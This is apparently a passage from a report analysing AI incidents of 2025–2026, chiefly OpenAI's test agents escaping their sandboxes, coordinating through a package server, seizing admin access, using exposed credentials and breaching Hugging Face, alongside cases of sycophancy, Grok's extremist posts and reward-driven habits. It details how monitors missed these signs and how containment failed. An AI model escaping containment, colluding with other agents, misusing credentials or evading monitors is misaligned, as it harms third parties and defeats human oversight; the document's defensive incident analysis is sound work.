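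Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' vague concern and released the update.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because people tend to like both flattering models and better ones. In a hypothetical example, 10% of updates have a serious character flaw, and testers express unease about 60% of flawed updates and 20% of sound ones. Unease from testers therefore raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 25%. If users are equally likely to approve of flawed and sound updates, their approval leaves the probability at 25%, which would probably justify a few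 more days of testing.

How much weight the testers' unease deserved depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI does not report. In hindsight, people easily remember the one correct warning and forget the mistaken ones. OpenAI nevertheless called its decision to release the update wrong, and said it would now let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

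By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the model's excessive flattery clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. The prompt change mitigated much of the harm, although the fault was in the training.

### Grok's extremist posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic abuse. Several explanations appeared within days. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to an instruction that xAI had added to the system prompt the previous weekend, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction on the day of the posts. It was natural to suspect the prompt, because in May xAI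 had blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt for another series of offensive posts.

Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who had worked at Twitter, doubted this. He thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a single line in a prompt, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* Musk said that Grok had been too compliant and that users had manipulated it. Messing thought this explanation was partly right but could not account for all the posts.

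On 11 July xAI gave a different cause. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had reactivated old, discarded instructions for 16 hours. By removing instructions and testing again, xAI traced the behavior to three of them: to be blunt without fear of offending people, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The weekend instruction that NPR had blamed was not among them, although it resembled the first. xAI also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced.

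The timing favours xAI's account, since the posts became a crisis within a day of the update. An instruction to match the tone of a post also explains why Grok became extreme in conversations that were already extreme. But only xAI could run the tests, and it had a reason to blame a software mistake rather than its model or its deliberate instructions.

Even if xAI's tests were sound, they show only that Grok would not have behaved this way without those three lines, and do not rule out faults in the model. The lines explain why Grok changed on that day, but not why it went as far as praising Hitler. Messing would have expected the training to prevent such posts, or a separate filter to block them. A different model given the same instructions might only have become rude.

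### OpenAI's goblins

A training effect can also develop gradually. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures far too often. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model addressed them in an oddly familiar way. OpenAI examined the model's verbal habits and included the word "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen it in a few responses. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. This did not seem alarming, because an occasional mention of goblins is harmless.

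The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and investigators found it concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. If the model had merely picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

A third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without the Nerdy personality's system prompt, so that prompt's request for playful language could not fully explain them. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures, and found that the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. As training made goblin mentions more common under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit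 had spread from one setting to the others, and that later training on text the models had written could reinforce it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and the word "goblin" became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality but still used the word more than its predecessor, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress it.

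### Serving faults, product changes and training effects

All these complaints could reach a company in the same words, that the model had got worse or become strange. Responders could distinguish the causes by checking where the symptom stayed the same and where it changed. The table gives the results a responder would usually expect from three comparisons.

| Comparison | Fault in serving the model | Change in the product | Effect of training |
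|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, prompt and settings on other servers | Symptom changes or disappears | Symptom remains | Symptom remains |
| Same model without the product's prompt and settings | Symptom remains on the faulty servers | Symptom disappears | Symptom usually remains, perhaps more weakly |
| Earlier model with the same prompt, settings and servers | Symptom often remains | Symptom often remains | Symptom disappears or becomes rarer |

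Customers can run some of these comparisons. The wrong TPU configuration and the compiler bug in 2025 affected Anthropic's own service but not Amazon's or Google's, so a customer with access to Anthropic's service and one of the others could have sent the same prompts to both. Detecting rare faults would still have required many prompts. In April 2026 a developer could have compared Claude Code with direct requests to the model, which were unaffected by the three problems. Almost no outsider could have traced the goblins to a reward signal, because only OpenAI had the training records.

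The comparisons work less well when the symptom depends on two layers together. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files while working in Codex. According to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux quoted in Willison (2026), this happened most often when users had given Codex full access to the computer without a sandbox or automatic review of its actions. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that identifies the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder itself by mistake. The damage depended on both the model's error and its permissions, and restricting access would have prevented most of it without any change to the model.

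## Security alerts that turned out to be AI agents, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running in a research and evaluation environment, not a customer product, and without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models. Still, like anyone on call for a deployed system, the staff who received the alerts saw strange network traffic and then a failed server, and had to decide what each meant. OpenAI realised that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face nearly eight weeks after one of its teams first noticed something unusual.

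The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. It gives exact UTC times for many of the agents' actions but much less detail about what the staff were thinking. Outsiders cannot check its description of internal decisions.

### Signs before the break-in

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software from a package server inside the company, and that server could reach the internet. In May some agents received training tasks they could not complete. One needed a protein database file it could not reach, and on 12 May it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI had intended to work separately were exchanging messages through the server. By 26 May agents had also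 exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say how it interpreted this, and the technical report describes no action in response. On 26 May, agents also used login tokens that Hugging Face users had publicly exposed to create a repository there. It is unclear whether the team knew that the agents had reached another company's service. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this episode to the July break-in.

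On 27 June a monitoring tool sent an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. They apparently did not know that the agents had given themselves administrator accounts on the server the previous evening.

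The next symptom, the failure of the package server late on 4 July, looked like an ordinary outage. The agents' traffic had overloaded the server. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes, and they opened a security incident at 19:50. By then the agents had held administrator access for almost nine days.

Responders treated the server as a compromised machine to repair. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than six hours after the incident opened. OpenAI reported the vulnerability to the software's maker and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

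The repair was quick and careful, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and the rebuild erased it only as a side effect. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. An observer could have taken these failures as evidence that the repair worked, but they also showed that agents were still trying to get out.

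At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a different route, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online and at most about a day after the tests restarted. By that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the rebuild to 8 July, which would make the 47-hour gap shorter.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July they obtained confidential data from one of its production servers, and by 16:07 they were running their own commands there. The break-in lasted about 58 hours, until their last recorded action at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access.

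Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". If that means Monday at the earliest, the company recognised the attack between 43 and 58 hours after it began. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise in its security telemetry, and says that correlating several signals revealed the compromise.

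Two secondary accounts of the longer timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July disagree about what caused the delay. According to TryHackMe's *The Agent That Went Rogue*, a security training exercise based on the case, the monitoring had combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not raise the alert's priority or page anyone. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* agrees that the priority was not raised but says the signals were not correlated while the attack was under way. Hugging Face's first statement fits TryHackMe's version better, though the correlation may have come late. A company can fix a missing page by changing an alert rule, but it needs better detection if its monitoring fails to connect the signals.

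The weekend may also have slowed the response. About two thirds of the agents' recorded actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday, according to noze's daily counts. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this had not always happened before.

Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the whole campaign, including some outside Hugging Face's systems. In the extracts posted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company explains that most of these actions led nowhere and that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failures. So many actions make it harder to work out what an intruder achieved, but they should make the intrusion easier to detect, because each one is another chance to trigger an alert. If one action in a thousand did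 so, 17,600 actions would produce about 18 alerts. Hugging Face's monitoring did produce signals, so the difficulty was connecting them and getting them to a person.

Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, and thought it was probably built on a tool for security research. It could not identify the model, but said it might have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely available model with no restrictions. Both possibilities were wrong, because the agents came from an AI company's own test, a cause with little precedent. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

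### How the two investigations met

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It evidently thought the disclosure described someone else's attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, lists the enquiry under 16 July.

OpenAI already had reason to consider that its own agents might be responsible. Twelve days earlier, its responders had found that agents from its tests had taken over a server. Hugging Face's statement described a swarm of agents working from short-lived sandboxes, which resembled those tests. But the description could also have fitted another laboratory's agents or a criminal group's, so the resemblance alone was weak evidence. Searching OpenAI's network records for traffic to Hugging Face that weekend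 would have been a better test. OpenAI later dated many of the agents' steps to the minute, so records of those steps existed, although reconstructing them may have taken days.

Two days after the call, at 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool sent an alert about unusual requests involving accounts and permissions on the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. At 17:34 an agent also solved one of the test's challenges in the intended way, which on its own would have looked like a successful test.

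This alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agents' activity at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and OpenAI says the attack on its infrastructure was not part of the events that led there. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the break-in at Hugging Face and said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is accurate for the events of 19 July, but the technical report mentions no alert that detected the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI again, linking the Hugging Face attack to them might have depended on Hugging Face.

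On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from a third-party account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face also reported that it had come across the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation.

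Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. The agents had collected some credentials that users had exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could also have found them. The server's name could have meant that OpenAI was another victim of the same intruder. The shared storage account is much harder to explain by coincidence, and OpenAI knew that its own agents had used it.

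Nobody had connected these facts on the 17 July call, probably because it was about what had happened to a customer's data. Three days later, the companies were comparing specific credentials and accounts and could check whether they matched.

The table shows the number of days from each sign to the first break-in at Hugging Face, on 11 July, and to the day OpenAI connected the two cases. It uses 26 May for the team's observation, though OpenAI gives only an approximate date.

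| Sign | Response at OpenAI | Days before the break-in | Days before the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access, about 26 May | None described | 46 | 55 |
| Port sweep, 27 June | Let the test continue | 14 | 23 |
| Compromised package server, 5 July | Repaired it and resumed tests | 6 | 15 |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | Asked about its own data the next day | – | 4 |
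| Unusual account requests, 19 July | Stopped the test and investigated | – | 1 |

### How long the agents' other intrusions lasted unnoticed

The Hugging Face attack was one of several intrusions by OpenAI's agents that summer, and different people discovered them in different ways. The delays below run from the agents' first dated step to when someone recognised the intrusion or, for Hugging Face, had cut off the agents.

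| Intrusion | First dated step | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator access to OpenAI's package server | 26 June, 20:15 | Responders were repairing an outage | Almost 9 days |
| Storage account at another company | 9 July, 18:59 | OpenAI investigated the alert of 19 July | About 10 days |
| Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's own monitoring | At most 58 hours |
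| Administrator access to the rebuilt package server | 13 July, 08:46 | OpenAI investigated the alert of 19 July | At least 6 days |

Hugging Face recognised its intruder faster than OpenAI recognised the others, though the comparison is not entirely fair because the attack on Hugging Face was large and touched many systems within two days. Hugging Face could also interpret what it saw more easily, because nobody there expected agents to be running commands on its production servers, while OpenAI expected its own agents to use the package server all day.

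OpenAI found some cases only when it reviewed its records. In an update on 28 July, the company said its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other public services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other evaluations. OpenAI later dated the use of the storage account in the table, but it has published no dates for the cases from other evaluations, so outsiders can't calculate how long those went unnoticed. They are therefore not in the table, and the delays it lists may not be typical.

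### When a known test explains the alert

Before the decision of 27 June, responders had correctly traced a port sweep alert to a test that asks models to attack software. Tracing an alert to a known test identifies the cause, but it does not establish that the test had permission to do what it did. The two are easy to confuse when the test is supposed to involve hacking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the alerts that responders trace to hacking tests come from a test whose agents have escaped their sandbox. A port sweep is about equally likely whether or not the agents have escaped, so seeing one leaves the probability of escape at 5%. Suppose also that agents in separate runs are 40 times as likely to be passing messages through a shared server if they have escaped. Finding those messages would raise the probability to about 68%. The on-call staff had looked well beyond the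 alert and knew that the agents were passing messages this way and using the server to move through the network. That evidence should have changed their conclusion.

A monitoring tool cannot make this distinction without a list of what each test may touch. Responders will soon learn to ignore the tool if it treats every sweep by a hacking test as an emergency, but it will miss an escape if it ignores everything that comes from the test. A more useful rule would compare the activity with the test's permitted targets and raise an alert when an agent sweeps the surrounding network, but not when it sweeps the machine assigned to it.

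OpenAI does not report how many alerts its hacking tests normally produced. If the staff had seen dozens of harmless sweeps that month, their advice would be easier to understand, though the message board would still have needed an explanation. Familiarity with hacking tests also cannot explain the other missed signs. The agents that started the message board in May were working on ordinary training tasks, and on 5 July responders opened a security incident rather than dismissing what they found as part of a test.

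### Divided knowledge and missing categories

Several groups at OpenAI each knew part of what had happened. An internal team had seen forbidden internet access in May. On-call responders knew in June that agents were moving through the network, and the leaders of the July response knew that agents had gained administrator access. Somebody with all these facts would have recognised that agents in separate tests were cooperating, had been on the internet before and had taken over a server. That person might have hesitated to restart the tests connected to a rebuilt version of the same server.

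In June, the on-call staff knew about the message board, the movement through the network and the test responsible, and still advised against stopping. Better information sharing might not have changed that decision, but it could have changed the one made in July, when the leaders lacked facts that their on-call staff had established eight days earlier.

Another explanation from OpenAI is that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. The response of 5 July supports this. A security team usually faces an outside intruder, and the problem ends when the team removes the intruder's access and repairs the flaw. Here the intruder was a program that OpenAI was about to restart. The repair closed one route, but the agents still had the same reason to look for another.

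OpenAI later found that reason in the test itself. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. A security responder looking for a software flaw had little reason to sort the activity by task, though a researcher studying the models' behaviour might have thought of it.

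The explanation also suits the company, because it puts the blame on novelty rather than on anyone's judgement. A route out of an isolated network is a containment failure whatever its category, and security teams routinely deal with such failures. Even if the categories kept people from asking why the agents were trying to get out, people should still have noticed that it was happening.

On the published evidence, the best explanation for the decision in June is that the test was familiar, and the best explanation for the narrow repair in July is that no suitable category existed. Divided knowledge helps to explain why nobody corrected either decision. These explanations remain a judgement, because OpenAI has not published the reasons of the people involved. Allspaw used chat messages and interviews to reconstruct what engineers at Etsy believed. A similar study of the June alert would show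 whether the on-call staff considered an escape and rejected it, or never thought of one. OpenAI has since revised its escalation rules, and METR and Redwood Research have separately investigated the agents' behaviour.

### Whether the signs were enough

Critics had little information at first. OpenAI's statement of 21 July did not mention the signs from May, June or early July. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quotes Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, as saying that the company should share far more so that others could learn from the case. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) compared the attack with the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped, and asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI. That legal question is separate from whether OpenAI's responders misread the signs.

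The August report strengthened the critics' case. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that OpenAI staff saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that a second warning a month later did not stop the test. OpenAI partly agrees. The technical report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's blog post of the same day accepts some fault by saying that they should have, and acknowledges weaknesses in how the company escalated the warnings.

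Neither version includes the claim in The Next Web's headline that the earlier signals could have prevented the breach. OpenAI responded on 5 July, six days before the break-in, but its agents were back on the internet soon after the tests resumed. If the company had stopped the test on 27 June, repaired the same flaw and restarted, the result might well have been similar. To prevent the breach, OpenAI probably needed to recognise that the agents would look for a new route, and either cut off their access to the package server or keep the tests stopped.

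One objection is that the important signs stand out only because we know the outcome. This has some force for the observation in May, because training runs on this scale produce many oddities, most of them harmless, and nobody could point to an earlier case in which a company's test had led to an attack on another company. The objection is weaker for June, because the on-call staff noticed the signs and correctly understood what the agents were doing. The disagreement is about how serious that behaviour was. Judging this fairly would require knowing how often similar behaviour had ended harmlessly, which OpenAI has not reported.

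OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines the reasoning that models write as they work, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company used what it learned from the incident to improve how it detects this kind of behaviour, so a good result on the same incident is unsurprising. It also doesn't give a false alarm rate, so readers can't tell whether responders would have taken the page seriously.

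The vague observation in May was perhaps the best opportunity to intervene. According to Willison's chronology, OpenAI began training a highly persistent experimental model on 11 June, 16 days after agents first reached the internet through the package server. This model was apparently responsible for most of the later attack. OpenAI confirms that the model responsible trained while agents still had the message board and the route to the internet, and that its more serious unauthorised communication increased during training. Closing both in May might have kept the model from learning to communicate this way. By 27 June, it had been training for two weeks. It might have learned the behaviour anyway, because OpenAI believes it came partly from training in which agents were allowed to work together.

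## When to stop the system and when to report, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's on-call staff did not yet know how serious an alert was when they advised on 27 June 2026 that a hacking test could go on. Most triage decisions have to be made with this kind of uncertainty. They depend on how likely an incident is, how much harm an unnecessary stop would do, and how much harm would come from continuing through a real incident.

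### A threshold for pausing

Suppose an alert is real with probability p, a pause costs C, and the pause would prevent harm H if the alert is real. A team that pauses pays C whether the alert is real or false. A team that carries on suffers H with probability p, which averages p × H. Pausing is therefore cheaper on average when

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

If a pause costs $10,000 in idle computers and late work, and a missed incident costs $1 million, the team should pause whenever the chance that an alert is real exceeds 1%. It should therefore pause even if it is 95% sure that the alert is false.

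The invented monitor described earlier raised 5,085 alerts, of which 90, or 1.8%, were real. Pausing on every alert is worthwhile if a missed incident does more harm than about 57 pauses (5,085 ÷ 90). If an incident does as much harm as 100 pauses, the 5,085 pauses prevent harm equal to that of 9,000. If it does as much harm as 40 pauses, they prevent harm equal to that of only 3,600. With a better monitor, 47% of whose alerts are real, pausing on every alert is worthwhile once an incident does more harm than a little over two pauses.

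The rule assumes that a pause prevents the harm, but the harm may already have happened, or the agent may carry on. If pauses work only half the time, the break-even figure doubles to about 113. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an order to stop is of little use if an agent can still use its tools. It recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells a group of agents to stop and then checks that they have lost their access and are doing nothing.

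The cost of a pause also depends on how much of the system stops and for how long. The invented monitor sends an alert about every 20 hours, so half-hour pauses would leave the system idle 2.5% of the time, while with day-long pauses it would hardly ever run. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend its whole system unnecessarily. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises working out beforehand what can be isolated without breaking production and what doing nothing would cost. These are roughly C and H, which are easier to estimate before an alert than during one.

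Frequent pauses tire the people who respond to them. More than 98% of the hypothetical monitor's pauses would be false alarms, and the machine-learning engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed had learned to ignore alerts that were more reliable than that. If tired responders check too hastily and restart the system too soon after one real alert in five, the same number of pauses prevents only four fifths of the harm, and the break-even figure rises from 57 to about 71.

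H is the hardest quantity to estimate, because a few rare incidents may account for most of the harm. Suppose 89 of the 90 real incidents would each cost as much as 10 pauses, and one would cost as much as 10,000. The average incident would then cost as much as 121 pauses, so pausing on every alert is worthwhile. A company that hasn't yet had the most expensive incident would see an average of 10 in its records and conclude that the pauses are a waste of money. Much of the harm may also fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face in July. A company that counts only its own losses will set H too low and pause too rarely.

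These inputs are too uncertain for the formula to settle many real cases. It is more useful for revealing the assumptions behind a decision. Someone who lets a test continue at a 5% chance of an escape is assuming that an escape would be less than 20 times as bad as a pause.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI changed its escalation rules after the July incident. Its August technical report describes monitors that examine models' reasoning and actions and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as one for the violation of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour. Responders can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

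This reverses the burden of proof. In June the test continued because the staff saw no need to stop it, whereas a test should now stop unless the staff can show that stopping is unnecessary. The change matters only for alerts that nobody can resolve within 30 minutes. Suppose, hypothetically, that responders receive 100 alerts. Within 30 minutes they show that 60 are false and 5 are real, and each of the other 35 has a 4% chance of being real. Under the old default, those 35 activities continue, and one or two turn out to be incidents. Under the new default, all 35 stop, which is worthwhile if an incident does more harm than 25 pauses.

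The word "conclusively" sets a low threshold for pausing. If it means 99% sure, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real incident is above 1%, which makes sense only if an incident is at least 100 times as harmful as a pause. This seems reasonable for an agent that has broken out of its sandbox, but it would be excessive for every odd remark in a model's reasoning, so OpenAI needs a way to decide which alerts are severe.

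In August, OpenAI was still developing severity-based triggers, which would set a response for each level of severity. The behaviours it listed included attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and circumvention of another company's security controls. The message board that responders found in June would have counted as unauthorised coordination, no matter how familiar the test was. OpenAI was also working on tools to halt a particular type of agent or test across the company, which would make a pause less disruptive, and to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page.

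One weakness of the new rule is that "false" is ambiguous. If tracing an alert to a known test is enough to show that it is false, the rule would have let the June test continue too. The rule would have stopped the test only if staff also had to show that the agents had stayed within their limits.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have paged staff more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is based on a replay of the recorded activity, in which the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In this layered system, probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript before deciding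 whether a person needs to intervene.

According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had regained internet access about 76 hours before the break-in. The replay therefore seems to treat a later event as the escape, perhaps the one on the night of 9 July, when an agent gained control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox and then reached the internet. Paging someone then would still have left more than a day to stop the tests.

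Neither OpenAI's report nor Business Today's account names anyone outside the company who has repeated the replay. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its investigation, and METR and Redwood Research assessed how the agents behaved, but OpenAI does not say that any of the three tested the new monitor.

A case from September is better evidence, because the monitor was running when it happened. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. Business Today reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. However, a monitor that catches only half of such escapes would have had an even chance of catching this one. To judge the monitor, outsiders would need to know how many escapes it has missed.

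### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on the same problem. The guidance uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write "AI", because an executive order had told agencies to adopt the term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

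NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls and measures are the explicit or implicit limits the operator has set to define the task or keep it under human oversight. A near-miss is an occurrence that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

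A control incident is one in which an AI system is the source. It can also be a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, as happened in July. But it need not involve hacking. An agent might instead make unauthorised payments or move machinery it was not supposed to touch. Under this definition, an event can be a control incident even if the operator has not recognised it, so the agents' activity in June could qualify although nobody treated it as an incident at the time.

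"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an adversary caused. If someone hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is sensible for a laboratory that wants to know whether its model departed from its task, but it is less useful in the first half hour, when a responder who sees an agent copying files can't yet know whether an adversary told it to. The agencies do not recommend waiting to find out before stopping the agent.

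National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten practices. To detect trouble, operators should first define what each agent may do and where. They should then monitor the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the host computer and the network. Agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs. The agencies also recommend canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. No legitimate task should touch a decoy, so an alert from one is unlikely to be false, and pausing the agent in response is easy to justify.

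Operators should also have a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company following this practice would decide in advance what to shut down when a monitor goes silent. At FirstEnergy in 2003, operators took a failed alarm system's silence as a sign that all was well.

During a response, operators should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and check whether those agents were involved. They should revoke any credentials the agents obtained and rebuild compromised systems. They should also preserve the model's weights, its environment, the logs and the actions the system refused to carry out, as far as the investigation needs them. People should verify the key facts, and the agencies advise cross-checking with models from a different family than the one under investigation.

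Before restarting, operators should confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Passing a replay test doesn't rule out other flaws. After OpenAI's repair in early July, a replay of the agents' earlier actions would probably have been blocked, but the agents soon got out again through a different flaw. Senior leaders should also allow a restart only if they are satisfied with the remaining risk. This practice is closer to what was missing in July, because it would have required someone to tell them about the message board.

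The agencies' guidance also covers recovery from incidents during training, a problem peculiar to AI. Careless recovery could reinforce the behaviour involved or teach the model to do it less visibly, so the agencies want procedures that avoid both.

### Organisations that did not run the agents

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that NIST wrote its guidance for laboratories and left out the organisations their agents affect. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and believes the true number is over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

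The objection is right that the agencies mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they say the practices may also apply to deployers. The agencies do consider third parties. They tell laboratories to set up channels for reports from affected organisations and to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised. But they do not tell affected organisations what to do themselves, and a laboratory can revoke only the credentials it controls.

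He also points out that the four monitored layers omit identity, the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act on other people's systems. Those systems keep their own records, which the agent did not write and often cannot alter. His company sells security services and stands to gain from such advice, but the point about independent records is sound. Hugging Face's evidence about the shared storage account helped to show whose agents had attacked it.

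NIST had heard similar concerns at a workshop on 14 May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, and published its report on the workshop on 2 November. More than 400 people attended, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that participants doubted that isolating one machine would contain an agent with access to many services, and wanted containment to be based on the agent's permissions instead. They also noted that an AI system may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident, and that the vendor often controls the records a customer needs. They therefore wanted contracts to cover notification, evidence and audits.

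MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the workshop report's warning that conventional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. NIST plans to update its standard incident-response guide, SP 800-61. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would be the larger change, because a system can give harmful answers even when nobody has attacked it. The decline in the quality of Claude's answers in 2025 was a malfunction of this kind, and a guide limited to security would have given little help to the engineers investigating it.

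The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, also builds on SP 800-61. It separates the responsibilities of AI providers from those of the organisations that use their products. This is useful because a customer may see a fault first while only the provider has the logs to explain it. The framework also has sections on communicating with regulators and sharing information with other organisations.

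### When the reporting clock starts

NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. The October practices mostly encourage sharing, though they also include a reminder that companies must meet any legal duty to report.

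Three laws set duties to report AI incidents. The EU's AI Act has one rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines to the second rule. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Applies from |
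|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the serious incident | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, by type of harm | Under the code, awareness that the model was involved | 2 August 2025 |
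| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of the critical safety incident | 1 January 2026 |
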